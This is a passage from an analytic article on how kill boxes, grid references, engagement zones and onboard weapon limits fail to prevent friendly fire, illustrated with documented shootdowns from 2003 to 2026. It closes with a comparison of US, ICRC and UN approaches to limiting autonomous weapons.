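A diagram in *Global Area Reference System (GARS)*, from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes military maps, shows each cell divided into four quadrants of 15 by 15 minutes. Each quadrant is divided into nine "keypads" of 5 by 5 minutes, numbered like the keys of a telephone, so a cell contains 36 keypads.

| Latitude | Cell, in nautical miles | Area of cell, in square nautical miles | Keypad, in nautical miles |
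|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 by 30 | 900 | 5 by 5 |
| 33° (central Iraq) | 30 by 25.2 | 755 | 5 by 4.2 |
| 50° (northern Ukraine) | 30 by 19.3 | 579 | 5 by 3.2 |

The Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's volunteer auxiliary, gives the same figure for the equator in *Global Area Reference System*, an explanation it wrote for its search crews.

In the diagram's example, 006AG39, 006 is the sixth band of longitude east of the 180° meridian and AG is the seventh band of latitude north of the South Pole. The 3 is the southwest quadrant of the cell where they meet, and the 9 is that quadrant's southeast keypad. This keypad is in Antarctica and is still 5 nautical miles tall, but only about a quarter of a nautical mile wide. Areas with the same kind of name can therefore differ greatly in size, though the difference is modest within any one campaign.

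Smaller squares reduce the area that must be closed to protect people. If a friendly patrol enters an open cell at 33° north, closing the whole cell takes 755 square nautical miles away from the aircraft, while closing only the patrol's keypad takes away 21.

A safety margin also takes up a larger share of a keypad than of a full cell. If planners keep every aim point at least half a nautical mile inside the boundary, so that fragments and small errors stay in the box, a full cell at 33° keeps about 93% of its area, while a single keypad keeps 61%. A truck traveling at 60 km/h crosses the 4.2 nautical miles of a keypad in less than eight minutes, so a truck reported there ten minutes ago may have left.

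### How a place name became a permission

In the late 1970s, planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up a grid for controlling airspace quickly and called its squares kill boxes. According to Fillman and DeFore, the boxes were used to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

According to Neuenswander and colleagues, air forces in the 1991 Gulf War used kill boxes beyond the fire support coordination line to attack Iraqi ground forces. They give the size of the boxes as 30 by 30 degrees but evidently mean minutes, since they also describe the boxes as 30 nautical miles long. The boxes mostly served to keep aircraft apart. Pilots known as killer scouts found targets in particular boxes and directed other aircraft to them.

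No reference grid covered the whole theater, so crews also used kill boxes to identify locations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US air component labeled every square in the operations area a kill box and divided each into nine keypads of 10 by 10 nautical miles. A controller might then send a pilot to a kill box to refuel.

A kill box in Iraq could therefore mark an area where attack was allowed or simply identify a location, depending on whether it was "open". In an open box, land forces kept their artillery and other indirect fire below an agreed altitude, and aircraft could carry out interdiction, meaning attacks on enemy forces before they could reach friendly ones. A box that wasn't open could serve as a location reference for any purpose. A pilot who heard a box's name but missed its status would know where to go but not what was allowed there. The boxes also weren't part of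 the airspace control order.

After the invasion, reviewers recommended separating the two meanings. The first multi-service kill box manual, published in June 2005, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure and reserved it for attack. Controllers would send aircraft to a "cell" of a separate grid for refueling and other purposes. Some participants thought the term "kill box" was too barbaric, but the experts kept it.

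Colors became another source of confusion. A joint test that began in 2005 produced a rival concept, the joint fires area. Its draft manual contained about 85% of the information in the 2005 kill box manual but dropped the blue and purple types. US forces in Korea adapted the concept, using several layers of colored areas in which each color stood for an altitude level. A crew moving between theaters would therefore have to relearn what each color allowed.

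### Instructions that the software could not carry out

In 2008, the group revising the kill box manual declined to adopt the joint fires area in full because the concept depended on untested software that wasn't due until 2009. The group didn't know that the kill box had much the same problem.

The 2005 manual was written on the assumption that fielded systems would adopt its concepts. The US Air Force's main planning system, the Theater Battle Management Core System, produced the airspace control order in a standard message format. The 2004 version of the format reflected 2003 doctrine, which predated the manual. The agency in charge of the format added a code for kill boxes, KILLBX, to the 2006 version, but the planning system never adopted that version. In 2007, the Air Force decided to replace the system and stopped funding major upgrades, but the replacement still hadn't arrived in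 2022.

Fillman and DeFore report that nobody recognized the mistake until 2020, when the army and air force doctrine centers asked for a review. The 2014 and 2018 manuals contained many instructions that units couldn't carry out in their digital systems. Fillman and DeFore call these instructions "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect". Units in the field had been using the old format and local workarounds.

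Other doctrine had the same gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 airspace manual lists KILLBX as the abbreviation for a kill box and includes kill boxes among the things an airspace control order would normally contain. The software didn't offer that code, so a planner who followed the manual would not have found it.

Even experts disagreed about what the measures did. *Coordination Measures* (Roberts, Shafer and Pope, 2022) describes an effort to sort them out that began around 2010, as recalled by three airspace and fire support specialists. The three had believed that a restricted operations zone protected the aircraft inside it from friendly artillery as well as from other aircraft, but they learned that it did not restrict artillery. Joint manuals also listed some measures under fire support in one manual and under airspace in another. A working group cut 168 uses of the measures to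 97, in seven categories, and agreed that airspace measures would in future restrict shells too unless the firing unit coordinated first. The planning system's message format had already been frozen by then, so the system presumably couldn't adopt all of these changes.

That history mattered for the kill box because its airspace half had to be listed in the order as some kind of restricted operations zone, and the choice of zone affected how artillery software would treat it. In December 2021, the Air Land Sea Application Center tested a standard way of building a kill box in the old format. The test covered 16 systems and software tools across the services, including artillery computers, mission planning software and the E-2C radar plane. It produced a version that the joint force could send in the existing order and that the main artillery system handled correctly.

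The test was mainly about sending and processing the order. It wasn't designed to measure whether crews obey the boxes or whether boxes reduce friendly fire. Machines could now send each other a box's boundary, but the test confirmed that people at every level of the air-ground control system still had to track by hand whether each box was open to fire and the status of its airspace. This is the information that changes fastest and that a pilot most needs before attacking.

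### Counterfire radar zones

Artillery units use another kind of zone to respond to enemy guns. A counterfire radar tracks a shell in flight and calculates where it came from and where it will land. US Army commanders can draw zones that determine how the radar handles the result.

A critical friendly zone covers something the commander especially wants to protect, such as a headquarters. If the radar predicts that a shell will land there, it generates a request for fire on the gun that fired it. A call-for-fire zone covers enemy ground, and any shell fired from it triggers a request, wherever it is headed. The radar ignores shots fired from inside a censor zone, which keeps friendly guns from becoming targets.

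If $p$ is the point the shell came from and $q$ is the point where it will land, the radar generates a request when

$$(q \in F \;\vee\; p \in E) \;\wedge\; p \notin S$$

where $F$ is the set of critical friendly zones, $E$ the call-for-fire zones and $S$ the censor zones, and $\vee$ means "or". The radar can check all of this itself. But if a friendly battery moves out of its censor zone and into a call-for-fire zone, its next shot can produce a request to attack it.

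A request for fire has to be reviewed before it becomes an order. *Deliver Fires*, a chapter on artillery operations hosted by GlobalSecurity.org, separates locating the target, starting the request, and analyzing the mission to choose a method of attack. The radar automates the first two. The analysis is part of tactical fire direction, where officers can refuse a mission or choose another weapon. Someone also has to check that friendly troops and aircraft are out of the way. A coordinated fire line can shorten this work for targets beyond it, but the airspace still has to be checked.

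Software can also do part of the analysis, and units can set it to forward some missions automatically and hold others for an operator. People still decide in advance who may fire and under what conditions. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the joint force commander sets the criteria for attack through the rules of engagement and special instructions, and commanders also draw the zones. Whether a person examines each request depends more on the unit's procedures and software settings.

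There is pressure to skip that examination because the target may move before the shells land. Suppose an enemy gun leaves its position two minutes after firing. The radar needs 20 seconds to locate it, the request takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the return shells fly for 45 seconds. That leaves 50 seconds for checking, aiming and loading. If these take 90 seconds, the shells land 40 seconds after the gun has left and may hit anyone who is there by then.

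The shot itself is good evidence that the target was a weapon, and better evidence than a kill box gives about a truck inside it. But it doesn't show whether a family is sheltering in the next building. In 50 seconds, an officer can check the map for friendly troops and no-fire areas, but will rarely have time to get a camera on the gun.

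## Friendly fire and airliner shootdowns where these measures failed

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an object that their display labeled a missile. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning to base, killing both of its crew. Orders, return procedures and identification equipment should all have protected the aircraft. Investigators have explained this shootdown and several later ones in varying detail. In the best documented cases, more than one limit had failed before anyone fired.

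### A bomber that met the definition of a missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the US defense secretary, reviewed how Patriot batteries performed in that war. The batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no assigned air defense role, so in the formula for a bounded grant, $C$ contained two kinds of missile and no aircraft. This strict limit protected a friendly aircraft only if the battery correctly identified it as an aircraft.

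The Patriot computer sorted objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic challenge. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were very broad, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base from about 5,500 m. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly toward them, got no answer to their challenge and fired in self-defense.

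The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but the RAF board found that the rules weren't robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had classed as a missile. It also thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, a battery might miss a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had. But the sky over Kuwait was full of friendly aircraft, so the board was probably right to worry more about shooting one of them down.

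Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The coalition used two transponder codes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes.

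The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The ground crew had found Mode 4 working before engine start, a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A power failure might also have disabled Mode 1, in which case loading the Mode 1 codes wouldn't have saved this aircraft, although the board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

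The Tornado was also where it was supposed to be. It followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures didn't account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. A separate procedure covered aircraft whose transponders had failed, but the crew would have had to know about the failure to use it, and the board found the instructions on flying without a transponder misleading.

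*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure. The RAF board listed that failure as only one of eight contributory factors. The two accounts are compatible, since a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But narrower criteria might have prevented it too, and transponders will keep failing. The RAF's strike commander recommended that every aircraft exchange an electronic challenge and reply with a control authority after takeoff, and that a cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure.

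### A fighter that two batteries took for a missile

On 2 April, eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last e-mail home, White wrote that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns, and he described the "airborne highways" that the military had laid out for the more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq each day (UPI, 2003).

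The public record of the inquiry gives few details. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command's published summary didn't specify which procedures or explain why the batteries were wrong. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the release took more than 20 months because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman didn't know what the review had concluded. Investigators had decided against disciplinary action.

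While the inquiry was still secret, Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed. The published summary leaves that question open.

The Defense Science Board adds that one aircraft entered the system labeled as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile. The second label is more surprising because a fighter doesn't fly a ballistic path, but a battery classifies the track on its display, and that track can be wrong. Agreement between two batteries is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because batteries of the same type can share a fault in their software or criteria and misclassify a track in the same way.

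### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the Defense Science Board examined, and about 60 Patriot fire units were in the field. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties.

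That is a very low rate per flight, but a high one per shot. Of the eleven engagements in the board's summary, two were against friends, which is 18%. (The true share may be lower. The title of one briefing to the board refers to volleys numbered up to 15, so there may have been other firings.)

The two percentages differ so much because there were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. If $N_f$ is the number of friendly sorties, $N_m$ the number of enemy missiles and $f$ the chance that a battery will class a friendly sortie as a missile, the expected false alarms stay below the real missiles only when

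$$f < \frac{N_m}{N_f} = \frac{9}{41{,}000} \approx 0.022\%$$

A classifier that was wrong about one friendly sortie in 1,000 would have mistaken 41 sorties for missiles, compared with nine real missiles. This calculation understates the risk because it gives each sortie only one chance to be misidentified. Many sorties passed several batteries, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

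The board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also wanted safe return corridors, which are a sensible second safeguard when transponders fail. But the Tornado was already following a published return procedure. A corridor would have helped only if planners had routed it clear of the Patriots, or if the battery had received the corridor's details and checked them before accepting the computer's label.

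### Super Hornets returning to their carrier

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defense in the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. Late on 21 December, Greenwich time, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected and survived. The second missile missed the other jet by about 30 m. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire.

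A plan for returning to the carrier should have protected the jets. The Gettysburg hadn't taken part in planning the strikes. Its watch team didn't understand when they would happen, how aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond, according to Navy investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The air wing's air defense brief didn't reach every unit involved, and the air and missile defense commander hadn't fully approved it.

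The cruiser had also trained little with the rest of the group. It had operated with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had earlier cut a ten-day group exercise to two days.

The plan changed when the Houthis responded sooner than expected and the group reassigned more strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object. Later, as the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still approaching the carrier then seemed likely to be an enemy. The ship's system labeled the Super Hornets "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

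Electronic identification could have corrected that belief, but the cruiser's system for reading transponders was faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system had several intermittent faults and that the watch team didn't know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shots. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar plane overhead also had a fault.

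In this case and the Tornado's, the crews treated a missing reply as evidence about the target when the cause was broken equipment. How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friendly aircraft seem silent. If enemy missiles never reply, silence multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by

$$\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{friendly})} = \frac{1}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{friendly})}$$

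Suppose a crew starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a contact is hostile. If only 1% of friendly aircraft seem silent, a missing reply raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the equipment is failing and 20% seem silent, the odds rise only to 1 to 2, or 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why a watch team has to know how well its own receiver is working.

At 11:25 p.m. someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the battle watch captain didn't order anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to stop. A faster order might not have saved the second jet, because the ship launched both missiles within about a minute. It would have done more to protect the third jet and anyone else on approach.

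The investigators held the captain responsible. According to Task & Purpose, they found that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, cites poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the faulty identification system nor any engagement zone, which makes the equipment look less important than it probably was. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault wasn't confined to cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system since the shootdown.

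### An airliner displayed in the wrong place

Civilian pilots don't attend military briefings, so the authorities have to keep airliners away from air defenses or make sure the air defenses recognize them. On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It put its air defenses on alert for an American response but left the airspace over Tehran open to civil flights. A few hours later, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died.

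According to the March 2021 final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, the authorities kept the airspace open but required air traffic controllers to obtain military approval for each departure. The civilian side of this procedure worked for Flight 752, which had its approval, was on its assigned route and had a working transponder.

The missile unit had moved during the night, and according to the Iranian investigators its crew hadn't realigned the system with north afterward. The system therefore displayed every target more than 100 degrees clockwise of its true direction. The airliner was southeast of the unit, climbing northwest on a normal departure. On the display it was southwest of the unit and heading northeast, toward the capital, and the operator mistook it for an incoming missile.

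If the north reference is off by an angle $\delta$, a target at distance $r$ appears in the wrong place by

$$d = 2r\sin\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

A one-degree error shifts the apparent position of a target at 10 km by about 175 m, which an ordinary buffer would cover, but a 105-degree error shifts it by almost 16 km, more than any practical buffer around a departure route could cover. A perfectly accurate map of the route would have made the mistake more convincing, because the airliner appeared to be far outside the route. The display still showed the correct distance, so the range would not have alerted the operator. Comparing the display with an object at a known position, such as a landmark or an earlier scheduled flight, would have revealed the error.

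The operator also needed permission to fire, and the rules required him to hold fire if he couldn't reach the coordination center. His message didn't get through, but he fired anyway and launched a second missile about half a minute later. If he had obeyed the rule, the misalignment would not have harmed this flight, because the rule didn't depend on knowing where the target was.

This account comes from Iran's own civilian investigators, who relied heavily on what the armed forces told them about the missile unit's actions. A Canadian government team reviewed the case in 2021 without access to the unit's crew or the evidence in Iran. It found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, and held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the decisions that exposed the airliner to the risk. The airspace was undoubtedly open. The misalignment is plausible and fits the reported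 sequence of events, but no outside investigator has been able to check it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case has the least public explanation. On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began a major air campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and their crews parachuted to safety. Iran claimed the shootdowns, but the US military attributed them to Kuwaiti friendly fire. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a US official blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who mistakenly launched three missiles at the jets.

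Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. US Central Command said the fighting also included attacks by Iranian aircraft. The Kuwaiti pilot, unlike the Gettysburg's crew, may therefore have had reason to expect crewed enemy jets. It wasn't clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on.

A former US Air Force fighter pilot called the incident perplexing. He said that a pilot on an air defense mission should first challenge the other aircraft electronically, and that even an aircraft that doesn't respond isn't a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. This fairly describes how American pilots train, but it isn't evidence of the Kuwaiti pilot's orders, which may have been looser because his country was under attack.

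Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that by late September the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, had listed all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. Neither government appears to have published a full inquiry into the cause. It is still not publicly known which zones and routes were in force, whether the Kuwaiti pilot had them, what the transponders were doing, or whether a ground controller assigned the targets or approved the shots.

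If a controller told the pilot that the three contacts were hostile, the mistake began on the ground. If the pilot had an out-of-date list of friendly routes, the problem was in passing orders from one country's force to another's. If he fired without waiting for the approval he needed, better routes and transponders might have made no difference.

### Where each limit gave way

The failures fall into four groups: no useful limit existed, the limit did not reach the shooter, the shooter misjudged the target's position or class, or the shooter disregarded the limit. Most of the cases belong to more than one group.

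| Case | Limit missing | Limit not delivered | Position or class misjudged | Limit disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No return route planned around the Patriot batteries | Mode 1 codes not loaded | Bomber classed as an anti-radiation missile | No; the crew complied with their rules of engagement |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | Not published | Fighter classed as a ballistic missile | Launch procedures violated; details not published |
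| Flight 752, 2020 | No closure of the airspace to civil flights | None reported | Airliner displayed in the wrong direction and taken for a missile | Operator fired without the required permission |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | None reported | Air defense brief not fully circulated; return plan not understood | Jets taken for cruise missiles | Procedures not followed; calls to cease fire ignored or unheard |
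| F-15Es, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Jets apparently taken for hostile aircraft | Not published |

The column for misjudged targets is full partly because the table covers only friendly fire and mistaken attacks on airliners, which almost always involve one. The other columns are more useful for finding a remedy. For example, better discipline could have saved flight 752 but not the Tornado, whose attackers broke no rule.

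Some entries could go in another column. The Gettysburg's return plan counts as undelivered here, although some of the watch team may have received it and failed to absorb it. The two failures need different remedies, and a unit can't tell which one occurred from a record that the message was sent.

The table also can't show how often these measures work, because every row is a failure. A Patriot shot down the Tornado while its transponder was silent, but the risk of flying with a silent transponder depends on how many other aircraft did so and returned safely. If transponders were silent on 1% of the 41,000 sorties in 2003, or 410 sorties, one known loss makes the risk about 1 in 400. If they were silent on 10%, the risk was about 1 in 4,000. The Defense Science Board called the system's performance very poor but didn't publish a failure rate, so the public record isn't enough to choose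 between these figures.

The rate of mistaken shootdowns is even harder to estimate for the Red Sea. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, and more than 30 American surface warships have taken part in the fighting. Those numbers give some idea of how many chances there were to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, but estimating the rate would require a count of the times crews considered firing at a friendly aircraft and held back because of its route, its transponder or an order.

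Near misses are hard to count too. The public knows that the Gettysburg almost hit a second Super Hornet and targeted a third because investigators were already looking into the loss of the first. If the first missile had also missed, the Navy might still have investigated, but with no wreck to explain, it might never have published the findings.

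## Limits of area, duration and target type in autonomous weapons

The crews in those shootdowns could all have held their fire. Nobody can stop a missile that picks its own target and has no radio link once it has left the aircraft. Before launch, the crew has to load the limits on where, when and what the missile may strike, and the missile has to apply them with the sensors it carries.

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the user may therefore not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. On-board limits reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it.

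### Three limits on one missile

Brimstone is a missile that the European company MBDA makes for attacking armored vehicles, and the Royal Air Force has used it since 2005. The crew of a jet programs each missile before launch, and the original version then uses a radar in its nose to find a target on its own. The crew can restrict the search to one area, for example to keep the missile away from friendly troops. If the missile finds no target there, it destroys itself. It also compares radar echoes with the stored characteristics of armored vehicles, so it should ignore a car or a bus.

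Loitering munitions have similar limits. These small aircraft circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it, sometimes hours after launch. Israel's Harpy identifies targets by their radar transmissions rather than their shape.

In the formula for a bounded grant, Brimstone's search area is $Z$, and its range and self-destruct function fix $t_1$. The stored signature must serve as both the target class $C$ and the identification rule $I$, because a signature match is the missile's only evidence of what an object is. The missile has no protected list $N$ unless the crew draws the search area to exclude protected places.

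Suppose a crew fires a Brimstone missile at troop carriers on a 5 km stretch of road (the details are invented). The missile searches only that stretch, within a minute of launch, and hits an armored ambulance shaped like a troop carrier. Some armies build both on the same hull, and radar can't detect a red cross painted on the side. The missile stays within its limits on area, duration and target shape, but it destroys a vehicle that the law of war protects.

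Other mistakes can happen even when the missile stays within these limits. A friendly tank that takes a wrong turn into the search area looks the same as an enemy tank of the same model. A vehicle can drive in after the crew last checked the road. The missile may also correctly recognize an enemy tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender, or one that soldiers abandoned last week and children now play on.

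The area limit also depends on the missile's navigation. If an enemy deceives the missile's satellite receiver, the missile may search outside the boundary while its computer shows it inside. The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 had a similar problem with a display that showed the wrong direction.

British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the choice of target, which ruled out the original Brimstone. The RAF obtained a version that can also follow a laser spot, and from 2008 crews could use the laser to mark an individual vehicle. The original missile's area limit, self-destruct function and stored target signature were evidently not enough in a war where fighters and civilians used the same roads.

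### How much a smaller search area helps

A simple model shows what a limit on area achieves. Suppose that vehicles are scattered at random, and that the missile attacks the first one that matches its stored signature. Let $r$ be the number of real targets per square kilometer that would match, $w$ the number of wrong objects per square kilometer that would match, and $A$ the area it can search. The chance that it finds any match is $1-e^{-(w+r)A}$, and the chance that the first match is wrong is $w/(w+r)$. The chance that it strikes a wrong object is therefore

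$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{w}{w+r}\left(1-e^{-(w+r)A}\right)$$

Suppose there is one enemy tank per 10 km² and the missile recognizes 90% of them, so $r$ is 0.09. There is also one tractor or digger per km², and the missile mistakes 2% of these for tanks, so $w$ is 0.02.

| Chance of striking a wrong object | Search area of 10 km² | Search area of 50 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks are there | 12% | 18% |
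| Tanks have left | 18% | 63% |

While the tanks are there, making the search area five times larger raises the risk only from 12% to 18%, because the missile usually finds a tank first. Once the tanks have gone, the same change raises the risk from 18% to 63%. A tight limit on area is therefore most useful when the commander was wrong about where the enemy was. But when the tanks are there, the limit also lowers the chance of hitting one, from 81% in the large area to 55% in the small one.

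More flight time has much the same effect as more area if the weapon uses it to search new ground. It also makes the crew's last look at the area less useful, since more people can arrive in the meantime. A bus traveling at 60 km/h can arrive from 1 km away in one minute and from 120 km away in two hours, so checking the surrounding roads is of little use for a weapon that loiters for two hours.

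Timers can also fail. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which countries are now discussing autonomous weapons, already contains a binding time limit in its amended protocol on mines. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or guns must self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore outlast the first deadline and ten the second. The limit is precise and testable, but it does not restrict who can set off a mine that is still active.

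### The American clause on time and area

Directive 3000.09 makes limits on time and area a design requirement. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a period, an area and other operational and environmental constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

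The clause sets no maximum area or duration. A commander may intend a search of 2 km² for a minute or 500 km² for a day, and a weapon that stays within the intended limits meets the requirement. Someone has to turn the commander's intention into coordinates and minutes, because the weapon can't check anything less precise. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the weapon must stop, but it won't do so if it has lost its position without detecting the error.

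Before formal development begins, three senior officials must verify that the design meets the clause and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacking equipment don't need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it when there is an urgent military need, but the policy on time and area still applies.

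Under the directive, limiting a weapon to an area and a target type does not count as a human choosing the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. By these definitions, a missile like Brimstone would be semi-autonomous if the crew fired it at one column and timed the shot so that its radar would probably detect only that column, but autonomous if the crew sent it to find any tanks in a valley.

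The directive's exclusions include mines and cyberspace capabilities, so a cyber-defense agent could run on the Pentagon's own networks without the clause on time and area applying to it.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, warning that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops. He praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). His description is generous, because the directive leaves the size of the area to the commander.

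Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework. CSIS wants a broader change that would treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A search area stored in one missile would limit only the last part of that chain. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised text.

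### The Red Cross position and the UN draft

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants binding limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and it suggests confining their use to situations where no civilians are present. In a working paper for the last session of the UN's expert group, ICRC (2026) proposed adding to the group's text the ban on targeting people and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature".

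A tank is a military objective by nature. A school becomes one only through use, for example while soldiers are firing from its windows, and may stop being one when they leave. A stored signature can describe a tank but can't show whether soldiers are still in the school. The ICRC's rule would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets that a sensor has some chance of recognizing, though it wouldn't protect a tank crew that is surrendering.

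Some of the same limits appear in the work of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, the UN body in which governments discuss possible rules under the 1980 convention. In 2023, the group agreed that states should limit the target types, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), is more specific. It asks states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the "geographical scope" and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.

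| | ICRC | UN draft of December 2025 | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and duration | Binding limits on both | States should restrict both | Whatever the commander and operator intend |
| Scale | Binding limit | States should restrict the number of attacks | No separate limit |
| Target type | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people | States should restrict the types | No general ban, but weapons that select people need senior approval |

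Unlike the American clause, the draft gives a reason for its limits. If a commander can't predict what a weapon will do in an area of 500 km², the area is too large, even if the commander intended it to be that size. But the draft's "should" is weak, and each state would decide how much restriction is enough.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from July and 3 September, so the final wording may differ from the December draft.

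The states agreed on the text but not on its legal force. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and didn't require constant human control over a weapon. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### What the review conference decided

Countries met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st for the convention's seventh review conference. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants settled on "develop" instead.

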